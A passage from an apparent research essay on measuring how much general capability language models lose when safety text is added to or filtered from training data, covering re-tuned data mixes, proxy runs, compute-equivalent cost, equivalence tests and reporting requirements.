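A loss that disappears after re-tuning was a rebalancing effect. A loss that remains is a cost of the intervention, at least with that amount of tuning. An invented example shows why both arms need the search:

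| Average on held-out benchmarks (%) | Old mix | Re-tuned mix |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| With safety text | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| Loss | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Here, 2.5 of the 3 points were a rebalancing effect. If the developer had re-tuned only the safety arm, the safety text would have seemed to improve the model, because that arm's 60.5% is higher than the old baseline's 60.0%. If the safety arm had reached only 58.2% with both arms re-tuned, the remaining loss would have been 2.8 points, and the tuned-mix explanation would have been largely wrong.

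The third step uses new seeds because a search tends to select runs that scored well by chance. The developer also has to measure misalignment again, because the new mix may have weakened the safety benefit.

The tuning budget should cover the training settings too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that minor changes to small models' training settings can change which dataset looks best, and argues that a fair comparison needs settings tuned for each dataset. Adding 1% of new text probably leaves the best learning rate almost unchanged, but the choice could matter a lot in continued pretraining, where synthetic documents were half the text. Reflection AI searched for a midtraining learning rate that balanced learning against forgetting and settled on 5% of the pretraining peak, compared with the 75% that Tice and colleagues used. Its model and schedule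 were very different, so 5% may not suit a small model, but the gap is large enough to justify testing several rates before attributing a late loss to the documents.

### What small runs can stand in for

Developers can't search over mixes with full-sized models, so the second step depends on small proxy runs. These runs are good for ruling out poor mixes and useful for testing larger doses. A developer could train small models with 1%, 3% and 10% safety text and see whether the capability loss grows with the share, which would suggest that the documents caused it rather than noise. Reflection AI tests new midtraining sources similarly, by making each source half of the data in a small run.

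Proxy runs are much less reliable for estimating how much capability the final model will lose. Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one token). The best data mix can also change with scale. When the company sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers, its smallest test models did best with only the top three tiers and its largest with the top six. Minder and colleagues saw a small capability drop only in their larger models, so a developer who tested only the smaller size would have missed it.

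Extrapolating from several small models also has limits. Heineman and colleagues used models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On MMLU and three other tasks, the predictions were off by about 2 to 3% of the score. At a score of 50%, that is 1 to 1.5 points, about as large as the cost a developer would want to detect. Some of this error would cancel if it affected both arms equally, but checking that would require training the larger models.

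A short proxy run should also repeat its data about as often as the full run does. A full run may go through some sources several times, while a short run goes through them once. Reflection AI therefore shrinks each source in proportion to the length of the run, which keeps the number of passes about the same. The aligned documents pose a similar problem because they contain about 2,800 versions of each scenario. A run one tenth as long should use a tenth of the scenarios with all their versions. If it used every scenario with 280 versions each, the text would be less repetitive than in the full run, and the proxy might not show the harm that repetition does.

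The final comparison therefore has to take place at full size, or at least at the largest size the developer can afford to repeat.

### Compute-equivalent cost

A loss of two benchmark points is hard to weigh against a safety benefit or to convert into money. Developers can instead estimate how much more training the changed model would need to match the baseline. They train the baseline recipe at several sizes, plot prediction loss on held-out text against computing power, and fit a curve. Reflection AI uses the form

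*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*.

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *L* is the loss and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent *b* is negative, so the loss falls as computation grows. To calculate the compute efficiency, the developer uses the baseline curve to find how much computation the baseline would need to match the changed model's loss, then divides that by the amount the changed model used. A value of 0.9 means that the baseline would have needed 90% as much computation to reach the same loss.

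Suppose *C* is measured in full baseline runs and the fitted curve is

*L*(*C*) = 0.7 × *C*⁻⁰·¹ + 1.8.

With one unit of compute, the baseline reaches a loss of 2.500 and the safety model reaches 2.505. Subtracting 1.8 from 2.505 and dividing by 0.7 gives 1.00714. Raising that to the power 1/(−0.1), or −10, gives 0.931, so the safety model is 93.1% as efficient as the baseline. If this ratio holds for a slightly longer run, the safety model needs 1/0.931, or 1.074, times the compute to match the baseline's loss. That would add about $2,600 to a $35,000 run and $7.4 million to a $100 million run.

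In this example, a 0.2% increase in loss became a 7% increase in computing power because the curve is nearly flat. The measure can reveal small drops in capability, but it also magnifies noise. Reflection AI found that it could distinguish a change from training and sampling noise only if the change exceeded 5%. On the curve above, 5% corresponds to a difference in loss of less than 0.004.

Developers can also use this unit to compare safety interventions with ordinary decisions about data. Reflection AI reports that replacing DCLM's quality classifier with its own made training 35% more efficient, as measured on general web text. A safety intervention with a 5% capability cost would have a much smaller effect, but the cost would still count because a developer could adopt the better classifier without the safety text.

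A separate calculation for each domain is more informative than a single overall figure. Rathi and Radford used this method to show how far filtering had set back medical knowledge, which was the intended effect. The same calculation on text the developer wants the model to learn measures the unintended loss of capability. An intervention might be 99% efficient on general web text but 80% efficient on machine-learning papers, and a company that sells a research assistant would care mainly about the second figure.

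The method assumes that more of the same training would close the gap. This is reasonable if the model lacks knowledge that it would learn gradually from ordinary text, but not if it has become worse at giving its answer in the expected form. A small change to post-training might fix the second problem, whereas a longer pretraining run might not.

### Showing that a loss is negligible

A small, noisy experiment can easily miss a real loss, so a developer who claims that the loss is negligible needs an equivalence test. The developer starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. In practice, the developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. If the interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.3, the developer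 can claim that the recipes are equivalent within 2 points but not within 1.

The developer has to state the margin before seeing the scores, because afterwards they can always pick one slightly wider than the interval.

If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe and *δ* is the margin, the number of runs needed in each arm is about

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × *σ*² / *δ*², or 21.6 × *σ*² / *δ*².

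The first 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence to 5%. The second 1.645 gives the experiment a 90% chance of success when the true difference is zero. The table compares an assumed deviation of 1 point with two deviations that Madaan and colleagues measured. The prices are for two arms at $35,000 a run.

| Standard deviation (points) | Where it comes from | Runs per arm, 2-point margin | Price | Runs per arm, 1-point margin | Price |
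|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Assumed | 6 | $420,000 | 22 | $1.54 million |
| 0.80 | ARC Challenge | 4 | $280,000 | 14 | $980,000 |
| 0.57 | MMLU, lettered | 2 | $140,000 | 8 | $560,000 |

The formula assumes that the deviation is known. Estimating it from the same runs usually requires about one more run per arm, and adding a placebo arm increases the number of runs by half. Of the two measured deviations, the ARC Challenge figure is probably safer to use, because the models were close to guessing on lettered MMLU. Both figures may be too low here because they exclude variation from reshuffling and post-training. But Madaan and colleagues found that the variation stayed fairly constant as the models improved, which suggests that the figures may hold for longer training.

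A developer who only wants to rule out a loss can use a one-sided test. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the test needs 5 runs per arm for a 2-point margin and 18 for a 1-point margin.

These numbers are for an intervention that has no effect on scores. If it lowers scores by half a point, showing that the loss is under 1 point takes about 69 runs per arm, or $4.8 million. A strict margin is affordable only when the true loss is much smaller than the margin, and for most academic groups a 2-point margin is the realistic choice.

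The PIQA scores would be much harder to use. If chance gives them a standard deviation of about 6 points, as estimated earlier, a 2-point margin would require 195 runs per arm and cost nearly $14 million in total. Finding out why the scores are unstable, starting with the answer format, makes far more sense than averaging over that many runs.

Before deciding how many training runs to do, a developer could use Heineman and colleagues' method to estimate the noise from the last checkpoints of a published model, which would take very little compute. Where the learning rate falls to zero, as in midtraining, the last checkpoints may be more alike than separate runs would be, so the estimate could be too low.

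### Repeating only the late stages

Late interventions cost much less to test. Midtraining took 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens in each of Tice and colleagues' baseline runs, so its share of each run's $35,000 cost is about $3,200, if cost is divided by tokens. Six midtraining runs per arm would cost about $38,000 in total, and 22 per arm about $140,000. Continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens costs about $64 a run, so 44 runs would cost less than $3,000. Post-training would probably add a few hundred dollars to each run.

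The best use of a small budget would be three runs per arm, which should be enough to show whether the 6-point drop in MMLU recurs in the late aligned variants.

Repeats from one pretraining checkpoint can't show whether the result holds for others, and the much smaller drop on the filtered corpus suggests that the starting point may matter. A developer could train three new pretraining checkpoints with different seeds and run eight midtraining repeats per arm from each, for about $250,000 in total. That would still test only three starting points, so the 24 runs per arm would not be 24 independent tests of the recipe. The experiment also wouldn't test the effect of including safety text from the start of pretraining.

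### A margin for each benchmark

An average over seven benchmarks can fall by 2 points because one of them has fallen by 14, and gains on the others can offset an even larger drop. Adding aligned text end-to-end to the filtered corpus lowered the average by 1.1 points, but it lowered the score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, by 11 points, or nearly a third. A developer who checked only whether the average loss was within a 2-point margin could approve that model.

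The developer should therefore set a margin for every benchmark as well as for the average, which requires more runs. If each of seven benchmarks has a 90% chance of passing, and they pass or fail independently, all seven pass only 48% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes 9 runs per arm for a 2-point margin and 34 for a 1-point margin, again assuming a standard deviation of 1 point. Scores from the same run tend to rise and fall together, so the number of runs needed is probably somewhat lower.

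Noisy benchmarks need wider margins or better questions. Heineman and colleagues found subsets of existing benchmarks that distinguished models more reliably than the full sets, even with fewer than half the questions. The developer would have to choose the subset using other models, because choosing it after seeing the safety arm's answers would allow the same kind of tuning that caused the original dispute.

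### Filtering in a current model report

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. In the Beam report, Reflection AI describes removing near-duplicates to limit memorisation, filtering out sexual content, and deleting or redacting personal information. Its account of this safety filtering does not give the share of text removed or compare models trained with and without the filtering, so readers can learn little from it about the effect on capability.

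The company had the means to make the comparison, since it requires every change to the pretraining recipe, including the data mix, to be tested at several model sizes, and it publishes compute-efficiency results for its quality filters. It may have tested the safety filters the same way and left out the results. It discloses more about the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness in post-training, where Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests and refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones.

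Removing duplicates and sexual content probably does little harm to general capability, but Reflection AI plans future filters aimed at individual harms, and those could easily remove useful technical text. In its work on quality filtering, the company found that a standard set of rules for cleaning web pages would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its selected mathematics, science and code pages. One company's report can't show what others publish, but a developer with such an extensive testing setup could report how much a safety filter reduces capability with little extra effort.

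### What to report

A report on the capability cost of a data intervention should state:

- how much text the developer added or removed, on which subjects and at which stage, and what replaced any removed text;
- how many runs each arm had, what differed between seeds, and which runs the developer excluded;
- which benchmarks influenced the data mix, and how much tuning each arm received;
- the unrounded score on every benchmark before and after post-training, with the guessing level, the prompt and the answer format;
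- the margin, when the developer chose it, and the confidence interval for each difference;
- the compute-equivalent cost in each domain, with the range of model sizes behind the curve.
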